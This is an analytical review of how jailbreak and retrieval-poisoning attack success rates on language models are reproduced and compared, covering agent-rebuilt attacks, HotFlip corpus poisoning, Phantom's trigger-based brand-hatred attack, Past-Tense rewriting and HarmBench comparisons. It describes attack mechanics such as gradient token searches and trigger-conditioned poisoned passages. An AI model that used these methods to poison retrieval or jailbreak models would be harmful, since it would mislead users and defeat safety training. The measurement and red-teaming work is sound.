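When the code is missing or unusable, the team has to write the attack again. Fang and colleagues divided this work among three AI agents. A planner reads the paper and its appendices and writes down the algorithm, prompt templates and default settings. A coder turns the plan into a program and corrects it until it runs. An auditor compares the program with the plan line by line, without running it, and returns a list of faults. After a limited number of rounds of coding and auditing, the system tests the attack under the paper's settings.

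Building an attack took 28 minutes on average. The agents could read the authors' code for 22 of the attacks and had only the paper for the other eight.

On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. But overshoots and shortfalls cancel out in this average. Ignoring direction, the average gap was 5.9 points, and individual gaps ran from −16 points for an attack called ISA to +20 for SATA-MLM. (Fang and colleagues give an average of 5.7, because three of their printed gaps don't match the two rates beside them.)

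The direction of the gaps also depends on the published rate. On average, the 15 attacks with published rates above 90% came out 3.2 points lower when re-run, and the other 15 came out 3.7 points higher. A published rate near 100% has little room to rise, and it is also more likely to include some luck that a second run wouldn't repeat.

How failed requests are counted may add to the gaps. Fang and colleagues told the coder to let a program stop with an error when a call to a language model failed, and their system leaves those requests out of the success rate. Some of the rebuilt rates fit a list of 50 requests with a few missing. For example, 64.4% is 29 out of 45. If five requests failed in that test, counting them as unsuccessful attacks would lower the rate to 58%.

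### Repairs in one direction

Fang and colleagues also used a repair step, which favours agreement with the published rates. If a rebuilt attack's success rate was more than 10 points below the published one, another agent looked for differences between the program and both the plan and the original code, then changed the program. The system kept the new version unless its success rate was lower.

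Six attacks went through this step, and five improved. The average gap for all six shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without this step, the average gap over all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points instead of 0.26.

Four rebuilt attacks exceeded their published success rates by more than 10 points, and the system repaired none of them. But a rate that is too high can also mean that the copy is wrong. Fang and colleagues attribute SATA-MLM's higher rate partly to stronger retries, so the rebuilt program may be a better attack than the published one. It would be more neutral to investigate equally large gaps in both directions and set the number of repairs in advance.

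They also matched only one setting per paper, usually the most recent GPT model in its main results table. The small average gap is therefore decent evidence that agents can rebuild an attack well enough to get a similar rate in that setting, but much weaker evidence that the other rates in those papers could be reproduced.

### What the authors' code adds

To measure the value of released code, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the released code to read as well. The code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. The table's paper-only rates come from subtracting the gain they list for each attack, so the column averages differ slightly from these averages.

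| Attack | Published rate | From the paper alone | With the authors' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |

Using the code raised every attack's success rate, but it brought only GTA closer to its published rate. For the other four, the average gap from the published rate was about 6 points without the code and 13 points with it. A higher success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that code makes a reproduction more accurate.

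Code matters most for attacks like GTA, which runs a conversation over several turns and relies on many details that a paper is unlikely to describe in full, while EquaCode fills in a fairly simple template. Fang and colleagues found that the code mainly clarified details such as default values, prompt formatting and retries. Because they chose the five attacks partly for how much some had overshot, the average gain of about 20 points is probably larger than it would be for a typical attack.

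### Checking the method as well as the rate

Two programs can have similar success rates without carrying out the same attack. When Fang and colleagues removed the planner from their system, the resulting version of GTA still succeeded 94% of the time, close to the published 100%. The success rate does little to distinguish an exact copy from a rough one when the attack nearly always works.

The success rate fell to 46% for GTA and from 72.4% to 54% for ReNeLLM when Kimi-K2.5 replaced Gemini 3 Pro as the planner's model, although the agents had the same papers and code. A failed reimplementation is therefore weak evidence against a published attack until someone else has tried to reproduce it too.

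Comparing the original and rebuilt programs step by step gives better evidence. The Past-Tense attack rewrites a request in the past tense up to 20 times, stopping when the model complies. On three requests, both programs succeeded on the same two and failed on the third after 20 attempts. For one of the successes, the rebuilt program needed three rewrites and the original needed one. Fang and colleagues also compared the rebuilt code for four other attacks with the original code and found only minor differences. In slides for the ICML conference, they describe these checks as "not an exhaustive trace proof" for all 30 attacks.

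ReNeLLM passed this comparison even though the rebuilt attack's success rate was 13.5 percentage points above the published one. The original program picks a new temperature for each call, while the rebuilt one always uses 0.5. That may explain part of the gap, but checking would require running the rebuilt attack again with a new temperature for each call.

### When a rebuilt attack meets a newer model

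Fang and colleagues ran all 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models, using the same AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. This tests whether conclusions carry over to other models. TAP came within eight percentage points of its published success rate on GPT-4o but never succeeded on GPT-5.1. Meade and colleagues found a similar difference between models when they re-ran GCG.

The ranking of attack families also changed. Some attacks revise their prompts based on the target's answers, while others generate independent variants and keep any that work.

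| Target | Attacks that use the target's answers | Attacks that try independent variants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 26.8% | 50.9% |

The reversal depends heavily on one method. The second family has only five members, and two of them are versions of JAIL-CON, with success rates of 90% and 94% on GPT-5.1. The other three average about 23%, slightly below the first family's 26.8%. The results show that JAIL-CON works unusually well on GPT-5.1, but they are weak evidence that trying independent variants is the better strategy against that model.

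### Re-running a poisoning attack

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack that Li and colleagues re-ran. The attacker starts with a random passage from the corpus. At each step, the attacker picks one of the passage's 50 tokens at random and uses the retriever's gradient to find 100 promising replacements, then tests them on a batch of 64 questions and keeps the one that makes the passage most similar to the questions. After 5,000 steps, the attacker adds the passage to the corpus. To make several passages, the attacker first groups similar questions and runs a separate search for each group. The attack succeeds on a new question if at least one planted passage reaches the top 20 results.

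Li and colleagues re-ran this program and wrote a faster version, which cut the time per passage from about four hours to 15 minutes. A faster program doesn't have to change the goal of the search. If q₁ to qₙ are the question embeddings and a is the embedding of the passage, then

(q₁ · a + q₂ · a + … + qₙ · a) ÷ n = ((q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) ÷ n) · a

A program can average the questions once and compare the passage with that average instead of with every question. But a search that uses the average of a whole group may choose different tokens from one that uses a new batch of 64 questions at each step. Only running both programs can show whether this matters, and Li and colleagues give rates for both.

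Most of the original results held. The large exception was the retriever Contriever-MSMARCO. These are its success rates on Natural Questions:

| Planted passages | Zhong and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 84.0% |
| 50 | 80.9% | 96.0% |

Li and colleagues suspect that the 0.5% is a typing error. That could explain the gap in the first row, but not the gaps of 31.5 and 15.1 points in the other two. Correcting only the first figure to about 48% would also leave an odd pattern in the original results, in which nine extra passages add about four points and the next 40 add 28.

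The 80.9% is unlikely to be a misprint, because Zhong and colleagues also got 81.6% on this retriever with 50 passages of 20 tokens each, and 79.2% with 50 passages of 100 tokens each. A difference in the program, the retriever or the way the two teams ran the test would explain all three results better than a single typing error. An unlucky random start could have produced the 0.5%, since one passage comes from one search, but it is a poor explanation for the results with 50 passages, which come from 50 searches.

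Li and colleagues also went beyond the original experiments by testing HotFlip's passages on retrievers other than the one used to make them, and the passages did poorly. They say the original paper left open whether passages transfer between retrievers, but Zhong and colleagues had already reported success rates below 0.5% between similar retrievers and no transfer between different families.

In another test, the attacker had no sample of users' questions, whereas Zhong and colleagues had used large training sets from the same sources as the test questions. Success in this test depended on how many passages the attacker planted. The original rates are therefore a poor guide to the threat from someone who can add only a few passages and doesn't know what users ask.

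### Forty-three questions or 6,980

Readers can sometimes use arithmetic to work out a setting that a paper doesn't state clearly. A success rate from n questions is a whole number divided by n, apart from rounding. Li and colleagues' single-run rates on MS MARCO are all multiples of 1/43, so they apparently scored 43 questions. Nearly all of their averages over five seeds are multiples of 1/215, which fits five runs of 43 questions each.

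Zhong and colleagues list 6,980 test questions for MS MARCO, but several of their rates also match a whole number of successes out of 43 questions, including 20.9% (9 of 43) and 34.9% (15 of 43). Six of the 13 nonzero MS MARCO rates in their main results match in this way, when about one would be expected by chance. The other rates, such as the 75.2% for one passage on Contriever, don't match, so the results may mix two sets of questions.

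The confusion probably comes from BEIR, the collection of retrieval tests that Zhong and colleagues used. BEIR's test set for MS MARCO has 43 questions, and its development set has 6,980. A program that loads "test" for every corpus loads the 43-question set without an error message.

Testing on 43 questions gives a less precise estimate than testing on 6,980. With 9 successes out of 43, the true rate for similar questions could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. With the same success rate on 6,980 questions, the range would be about 20% to 22%. Li and colleagues' five seeds don't solve this problem, because every seed uses the same 43 questions.

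### When a re-run is really a new experiment

Researchers who invent an attack often run an older one for comparison, and readers may take the result for a reproduction. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) ran HotFlip with one passage against the retriever ANCE on Natural Questions. The attack succeeded on about 65.7% of the questions, while the original paper reported 1.0%.

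Su and colleagues used shorter passages of 30 tokens and only 2,000 search steps, which would normally weaken the attack. But they also cut the corpus from 2.68 million passages to a random sample of 10,000, so that corpora of different sizes would be comparable. In the sample, a planted passage makes the top 20 if it outscores 99.8% of the genuine ones. In the full corpus, a passage that outscores 99.8% would rank behind more than 5,000 others. The two rates are therefore compatible, and the 65.7% doesn't show whether the original 1.0% was right.

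### Finding the cause of a gap

Once the settings match as closely as possible, a team can look for the cause of a remaining gap by replacing one part of the original experiment at a time. This works best if the authors released their attack texts and the target's answers. The rates in this example are invented:

| Kept from the original | Supplied by the new team | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack texts, answers and verdicts | Nothing | 80% |
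| Attack texts and answers | Judge | 76% |
| Attack texts | Judge and target | 70% |
| Only the description of the attack | Judge, target and new attack texts | 55% |

Here the judge accounts for 4 points of the 25-point gap, the target for 6 and the new attack texts for 15. The team should therefore first check how its program generates the texts. The split can change if the team replaces the parts in a different order, because a judge may be stricter about some kinds of answer than others. Random variation also affects each step, so a difference of a few points may not need an explanation.

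The same approach could narrow down the cause of the HotFlip discrepancy. If Zhong and colleagues' 50 passages for Contriever-MSMARCO still exist, someone could add them to the corpus and measure how often they reach the top 20. A result near 81% would suggest that the two teams' searches produced passages of different quality. A result near 96% would suggest that the difference came from the retriever, the corpus or the scoring.

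For a jailbreak on a hosted model, the second step may be impossible because the original version of the model is no longer available. The team can still judge the saved answers again and compare the new attack texts with the old ones. If the judgments and attack texts match the originals and only the new answers differ, plausible causes include changes in the model, its filters, the message formatting, or the limits on answer length.

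Some gaps remain after the repair step. ISA still fell 16 points short, although the agents found that its main logic matched the original code. Fang and colleagues suspect details that the repair step couldn't change, such as message formatting and the default length limit. They didn't test those details separately, so their explanation is still a guess, and ISA's lower rate doesn't show that its inventors made a mistake.

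## Comparing rates from different papers

Most people who compare two attacks don't re-run either. They try to judge which is stronger from two published success rates, from papers with different test questions, judges and budgets. Sometimes a short calculation can correct for a difference between the papers. Otherwise, a reader can only work out a range, or note the difference and say which attack it probably favours.

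### Six checks

A reader can save work by checking the objective first, then the estimand, the requests or triggers, the corpus, the effort and the judge. For example, if one paper measures threats and the other measures refusals, there is little point in comparing their judges.

A reader can correct some mismatches between two papers' rates because the papers report enough numbers to recalculate one rate on the same basis as the other. For other mismatches, the numbers only narrow the recalculated rate to a range. If the numbers are not enough for a range, the reader can only disclose the mismatch.

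| Check | Correct it | Bound it | Only disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Subtract the no-attack rates, if the objective is the same | Rarely possible | One attack seeks refusals, the other threats |
| Estimand | Multiply the retrieval rate by the rate at which the model follows the document | Turn a best-of-K rate into a range of one-shot rates | A paper doesn't state the number of attempts |
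| Requests or triggers | Reweight the rates by category, or compare shared triggers only | Use the lowest and highest category rates | Each paper gives one overall rate on its own list |
| Corpus | Score the poisoned text against the other corpus | Adding documents to a corpus can't help a given poisoned text get retrieved | The corpora cover different subjects |
| Effort | Read both rates at the same budget, if the papers give curves | Treat the rate at a larger budget as a ceiling | One team tuned its attack and ran the other on default settings |
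| Judge | Judge the saved answers again | Use the rates from a strict and a lenient judge | Only one verdict per answer exists, from different judges |

Much of the confusion arises because papers use one name for different quantities. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) use "attack success rate" for retrieval alone, although they write that a successful attack must also change the answer. If the attacker's intended outcome never occurs without the attack, this retrieval rate is an upper limit on the share of questions for which the attack works.

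A best-of-K rate R also limits the one-shot rate. If the attempts are independent, the one-shot rate lies between

1 − (1 − R)^(1/K) and R

A best-of-5 rate of 89% could correspond to a one-shot rate anywhere from 36% to 89%. The one-shot rate is 36% if every request is equally easy, and 89% if extra attempts never help.

### Adversarial Decoding and Phantom

*Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced an attack that writes poisoned documents in readable English, whereas Phantom uses unreadable strings. A language model proposes the next words for each document, and the program keeps the partial texts that score best for readability and similarity to the target questions. Both attacks can make a model say that it hates a brand whenever a user's question mentions the brand.

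Phantom succeeded on 80% to 96% of questions with this objective. Zhang and colleagues give two separate rates for Adversarial Decoding. The retriever Contriever placed their document in the top five for 46% of questions, and Llama 3.1 8B made the hostile statement in 76% of those cases. Phantom's rates apparently include questions for which retrieval failed, so they should be compared with 0.46 × 0.76, or about 35%, rather than with 76%. The same calculation gives 26% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 36% for Gemma 2 9B.

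These products are approximate, because the two factors may come from different sets of questions. The paper describes 200 questions, 20 for each of ten triggers, but the 18.4% retrieval rate for the top result isn't a whole number of questions out of 200. It could be 46 out of 250. The rates at which the models followed the negative documents are all whole percentages, which suggests a third total, of 100 questions.

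The closest match among Phantom's targets is Llama 3 8B. The table averages Phantom's results over its three triggers.

| | Adversarial Decoding, Llama 3.1 8B | Phantom, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Document in the top five | 46% | 92% |
| Model follows it once retrieved | 76% | 98% |
| Overall | 35% | 90% |

Adversarial Decoding would reach 70% with Phantom's retrieval rate, but only 45% with Phantom's rate for the second step. Most of the gap therefore comes from retrieval, so the differences that affect retrieval matter most.

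| | Adversarial Decoding | Phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Ten company and product names | "amazon", "lebron james" and "xbox" |
| Poisoned documents per trigger | Three | One |
| Text | Readable, 30 generated tokens | Unreadable strings |
| Access to the retriever | Similarity scores | Gradients |
| Corpus | Test passages from MS MARCO, no size given | More than eight million MS MARCO passages |

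The number of documents can't explain Phantom's lead. The best of Adversarial Decoding's three documents must be retrieved for at least a third of the questions that retrieve any of them, so on its own it would reach the top five for 15% to 46% of all questions. Adding two documents to Phantom's one could raise its retrieval rate by at most 8 points. Using the same number of documents for both would probably widen the gap.

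String length could explain much of the difference. In tests by Chaudhari and colleagues, a 32-token string got Phantom's document into the top five for 18% of the "xbox" questions, and a 128-token string did so for 96%. Adversarial Decoding's 46%, with 30 tokens, doesn't look weak beside the 18%, although the 18% comes from one trigger and one document.

Requiring readable text seems to matter less. Zhang and colleagues adapted BEAST, a similar search without that requirement, to the same task, and its documents reached the top five for 53% of questions, 7 percentage points more. But BEAST also picks from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability, so a search that could use any token might gain more.

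The difference in triggers is harder to deal with, because "Xbox" is the only one that both papers used for this objective, and Zhang and colleagues don't give separate rates for their ten triggers. The choice of judge makes little difference here. Replacing the search for the hostile phrase with a sentiment classifier raised the 76% to 81%, which would raise the overall rate from 35% to 37%.

Phantom, as published, has the higher success rate on a few famous names when nobody screens the documents. The papers don't show that its rate would still be higher with equally short strings or on other triggers.

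Success rates also wouldn't show which attack is "stronger". Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a drug that keeps more patients alive may still have worse side effects or cost too much. Similarly, a poisoned document that succeeds more often may be easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how readable documents were, and set the cut-off so that the filter would catch 80% of the poisoned ones. With the cut-off set for BEAST's documents, the filter wrongly flagged none of the genuine documents. With it set for Adversarial Decoding's, the filter flagged 63% of them, which would make it useless. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 30 genuine documents, in which case the true rate behind the zero could be as high as 11%.

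The paper doesn't report this filter's results on Phantom's documents. If the filter removed more than about 61% of them at random, Phantom's 90% rate would fall below 35%. An attacker who expects such a filter might therefore prefer Adversarial Decoding, even though its published rate is much lower.

### Rates copied from other papers

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method as a jailbreak on HarmBench's 200 "standard" requests, which come without background text and don't concern copyright. Their table compares it with six other methods. Of these, they ran only BEAST themselves, on two of the three target models, and copied the other rates.

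Three of the copied rates for Vicuna-7B can be corrected. They match the rates that Mazeika and colleagues published for all 400 of HarmBench's text requests. A quarter of those requests are for copyrighted material, which the attacks almost never obtained from this model. For GCG, the weighted average of the rates for standard, contextual and copyright requests is 0.5 × 90% + 0.25 × 80% + 0.25 × 2% = 65.5%.

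| Attack on Vicuna-7B | Rate in the comparison | Rate on the 200 standard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Decoding | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 90.0% |
| AutoDAN-Liu | 66.0% | 89.5% |
| PAIR | 53.5% | 65.5% |

GCG and AutoDAN-Liu (the version of AutoDAN that starts from handwritten templates) each go from about 7 points behind Adversarial Decoding to 17 points ahead of it.

BEAST's copied rate of 89% comes from *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024), which used requests from AdvBench and counted a request as a success if any of five answers contained no refusal phrase. By the formula above, the one-shot rate could be as low as 36%, so it could be above or below 72.5%. The lenient judge may not have raised the rate much, since in a related test people considered the model jailbroken 96% of the time, compared with 98% for the phrase search.

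The 86% copied for COLD, another rival, matches the rate in *COLD-Attack* (2024) on 50 AdvBench requests with GPT-4 as the judge. GCG reached 92% in that test, 6 points more than COLD. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, GCG trails COLD by 20 points because the two rates come from different tests.

In the Llama column, the rates for GCG (21.6%) and PAIR (16.6%) match those in *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) for Llama 3 8B, but Adversarial Decoding's 73.5% is for Llama 3.1 8B. The 21.6% is also for GCG-T, a transfer attack that reuses texts developed on other models, while Adversarial Decoding searched directly on the target model.

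In the remaining two comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues ran themselves, Adversarial Decoding led BEAST by 9 points on Llama and trailed it by 3 on Qwen. With 200 requests, each difference has a margin of error of about 9 points if we treat the results as separate samples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their readable prompts are more effective than those of other methods, but these results don't support so broad a claim. Even if we accept the copied rates as printed, three other methods did better on Vicuna.

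Copying is risky because a single attack can have very different published rates. These are for AutoDAN-Liu on 7-billion-parameter Vicuna models:

| Source | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* | AdvBench, one minute of search, refusal phrases | 10% |
| *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* | The same, two minutes | 24% |
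| Mazeika and colleagues | All 400 HarmBench requests | 66% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | The 200 standard requests | 89.5% |
| *COLD-Attack* | 50 AdvBench requests, GPT-4 as judge | 92% |
| *COLD-Attack* | The same answers, refusal phrases | 98% |

The 10% success rate is a fair result for an attacker with one minute, but it would be badly misleading in a table of attacks that ran to completion.

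### Running the rivals again

*SilentRetrieval* avoids copied rates. Its author, Qian, re-implemented four rival poisoning attacks and ran them under one protocol, with one poisoned document per question, Contriever as the retriever, Llama 2 7B Chat as the target and GPT-4 as the judge. These are the results on Natural Questions, with a corpus of 361,000 passages:

| Attack | Document in the top ten | Success by text search | Success by GPT-4 |
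|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues' passages | 72.3% | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| GASLITE | 76.8% | 58.7% | 44.1% |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6% | 68.9% | 57.5% |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 78.4% | 62.8% |

PoisonedRAG reported a 97% success rate, using five documents per question and a text search to judge success. The stricter judge accounts for 16 of the 49 points between that rate and 48.2%. Differences in the number of documents, the corpus, the false answers and the target model could all contribute to the rest.

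SilentRetrieval's own rate changes just as easily. It rises from 57.5% to 69.2% with three documents per question instead of one. It is 41.5% in a corpus of 21 million passages, and 38.9% if the false answer must also persist across three rewordings of the question. A table comparing attacks could therefore make this one look strong or mediocre, depending on which rate was used.

A common protocol removes such differences, but the result then depends on how well one researcher rebuilt other people's attacks. There is some reason to doubt the version of PoisonedRAG in *SilentRetrieval*. In the CorruptRAG paper, a single PoisonedRAG text reached the top five for 99% of Natural Questions queries. In *SilentRetrieval*, it reached the top ten for only 78.6%, although the top ten is easier to reach. The two papers tested different questions, but a gap this large suggests that the attack in *SilentRetrieval*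 was different or weaker.

The papers also disagree about how fluent PoisonedRAG's documents are. *SilentRetrieval* measured an average perplexity of 413 for them, compared with 28 for ordinary documents, while Zhang and colleagues list PoisonedRAG as a low-perplexity attack. The version of PoisonedRAG that optimises tokens would produce much less fluent text than the one that copies the question, but *SilentRetrieval* doesn't specify which it rebuilt. A rebuilt attack would be more convincing if it reproduced the published 97% success rate under the original conditions before being tested under the new protocol.

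The baseline is also unclear. When Qian planted a document without the false claim, GPT-4 still counted 21.3% of the answers as successes. *SilentRetrieval* calls these successes incidental and gives no rate for a corpus with no planted document. If about a fifth of all answers would count as successes anyway, the false claim adds about 36 points, and the 57.5% overstates its effect. The unclear baseline also makes the rate for Zhong and colleagues' passages hard to interpret, because their attack was designed only to get passages retrieved.

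Joint-GCG has the highest success rate, but *SilentRetrieval* claims the best balance between success and stealth for its own attack. It uses the score

retrieval rate × success rate ÷ ln(perplexity + 1)

which gives SilentRetrieval 1,386 and Joint-GCG 1,008. Retrieval counts twice in this score, since an attack usually has to be retrieved to succeed. Without the division, Joint-GCG would win by 5,099 to 4,865, so the ranking depends on how much weight perplexity gets. *SilentRetrieval* leaves a version of Joint-GCG with a limit on perplexity to future work, and that version would be the fairer rival.

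Adversarial Decoding would have been a natural comparison too, since it also produces fluent documents. *SilentRetrieval* excludes it on the grounds that it works when the model generates text and doesn't poison a corpus. But Zhang and colleagues did plant Adversarial Decoding's documents in a searched corpus. *SilentRetrieval* also omits five other recent attacks because of problems with code availability.

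Two tests can disagree even when each uses a common protocol. Chen and colleagues, who made attacks compete over the same questions, found that GASLITE beat both versions of PoisonedRAG when each attack ran alone. In the results here, GASLITE trails PoisonedRAG by 4 points. Re-implementing attacks is still much better than copying published rates, because a reader can look for the cause of such a disagreement in a few known choices.

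### Shared benchmarks

Fewer rates would need correcting if every team used the same requests and judge. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents HarmBench as a response to the fragmented and inconsistent earlier tests.

HarmBench does seem to make rates from different papers easier to compare. *AutoDAN-Turbo* gives HarmBench rates for four older attacks on five models, and Mazeika and colleagues had already tested the same 20 combinations. The two sets of rates differ by an average of 4 percentage points, with the largest gap, 19 points, for TAP on Gemini Pro. These differences may come from settings that the benchmark's list and judge don't fix in practice, since *AutoDAN-Turbo* allowed much longer answers and ran the older attacks for as many iterations as its own.

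But a public list also lets people tune an attack to the test. AutoDAN-Turbo builds up a library of jailbreak strategies as it runs. For the published rate, it attacked the 400 HarmBench requests for five rounds, then attacked them again with the library frozen. Its success rate averaged 57.7% across eight models, compared with 33.1% for the next-best attack. Some of that lead may come from tuning on the test requests, which HarmBench's rules forbid.

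Developers can tune a defence in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues trained the model R2D2 to resist GCG, and GCG succeeded on only 5.5% of requests against it, compared with at least 30% against every other open model they attacked with GCG. TAP, however, succeeded on 61% of requests against R2D2 and 9% against Llama 2 7B Chat. A benchmark that included only GCG would have ranked R2D2 as by far the safest of these models.

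Two papers may also use the same name for different tests. *AutoDAN-Turbo* reports 100% on Orca 2 7B, which would require success on all 100 copyright requests. None of the 15 attacks that Mazeika and colleagues tried on that model succeeded on more than 4% of those requests. It seems more likely that the two teams judged responses to these requests differently, though AutoDAN-Turbo may be extraordinarily good at extracting copyrighted text. Separate rates for each type of request would show where the extra successes came from.

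Benchmarks also age, because their requests can go out of date and their target models can become unavailable. Mazeika and colleagues left out the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's models because the company didn't guarantee access to them after June 2024. Once a target is gone, nobody can test a new attack on it to compare with the old rates. Other targets leave little room to compare attacks. Zephyr 7B complied with 83% of the standard requests without any attack, so even a perfect attack could add only 17 percentage points.

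Teams can also agree on a bad test. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a definition that counts an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". If every team applied that rule identically, their rates would be comparable but wouldn't measure safety.

A public list of requests isn't enough on its own. A team can run its attack on the public list, so that others can compare the rate, and then on a fresh list of similar requests that nobody has used for tuning. A much lower rate on the fresh list would suggest that the attack was fitted to the public one.

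### Rates that developers publish

AI companies report attack success rates for their own models in technical reports, often called system cards. The same six checks apply when comparing these rates across models. For hidden instructions, the one-attempt rates given earlier were 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The second rate is nearly four times the first, but it is for a graphical interface without added safeguards, so the newer model isn't necessarily more vulnerable. To tell which model is safer, a reader would need rates from the same tasks, attackers, judge and number of attempts.

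Filters complicate comparisons between companies' models. Mazeika and colleagues couldn't turn off the filters around Claude and Gemini, while OpenAI's models had none as far as they knew. GCG-T succeeded on 2.7% of requests to Claude 2 and 22.3% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, but this doesn't show that Anthropic had trained its model better. A system card that gives rates with and without filters is useful both to customers, who care about the whole product, and to researchers who study safety training, who need the rate without filters.

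### A reporting checklist

If a paper or system card states the following, a reader can carry out the six checks and often correct a mismatch. Some rows apply only to poisoning.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Objective | What counts as success, with examples of borderline answers and their verdicts |
| Denominator | Whether the rate counts requests, questions or answers, and whether it includes failed retrievals |
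| Attempts | The number per request, and the success rate at each number up to the limit |
| No-attack rate | The rate without the attack, with the same number of attempts |
| Requests or triggers | Where they come from, how many the team tried and dropped, and a rate for each category or trigger |
| Searched corpus | Name, date and size; retriever and similarity measure; k; poisoned documents per question; separate rates for retrieval and for what the model does next |
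| Poisoned training data | Number and share of poisoned examples, the clean data, and any later training; rates with the trigger, with a near miss and without it |
| Attacker | Access to the target, knowledge of users' questions, and whether the attack adapts to the defence |
| Effort | Search steps, queries, computation or cost, and the tuning that each attack received, including rivals |
| Target | Exact version and test date, system prompt, chat template, precision, temperature, answer length and filters |
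| Judge | Version and instructions, with error rates from human labels on both flagged and unflagged answers |
| Uncertainty | Numbers of triggers, questions and seeds, and an interval that matches the claim |
| Rival attacks | Whether the team measured, re-implemented or copied each rate; the source and mismatches of copied rates; whether a rebuilt attack first reproduced its published rate |
| Materials | Code with library versions, saved answers and verdicts, and the attack texts where release is safe |
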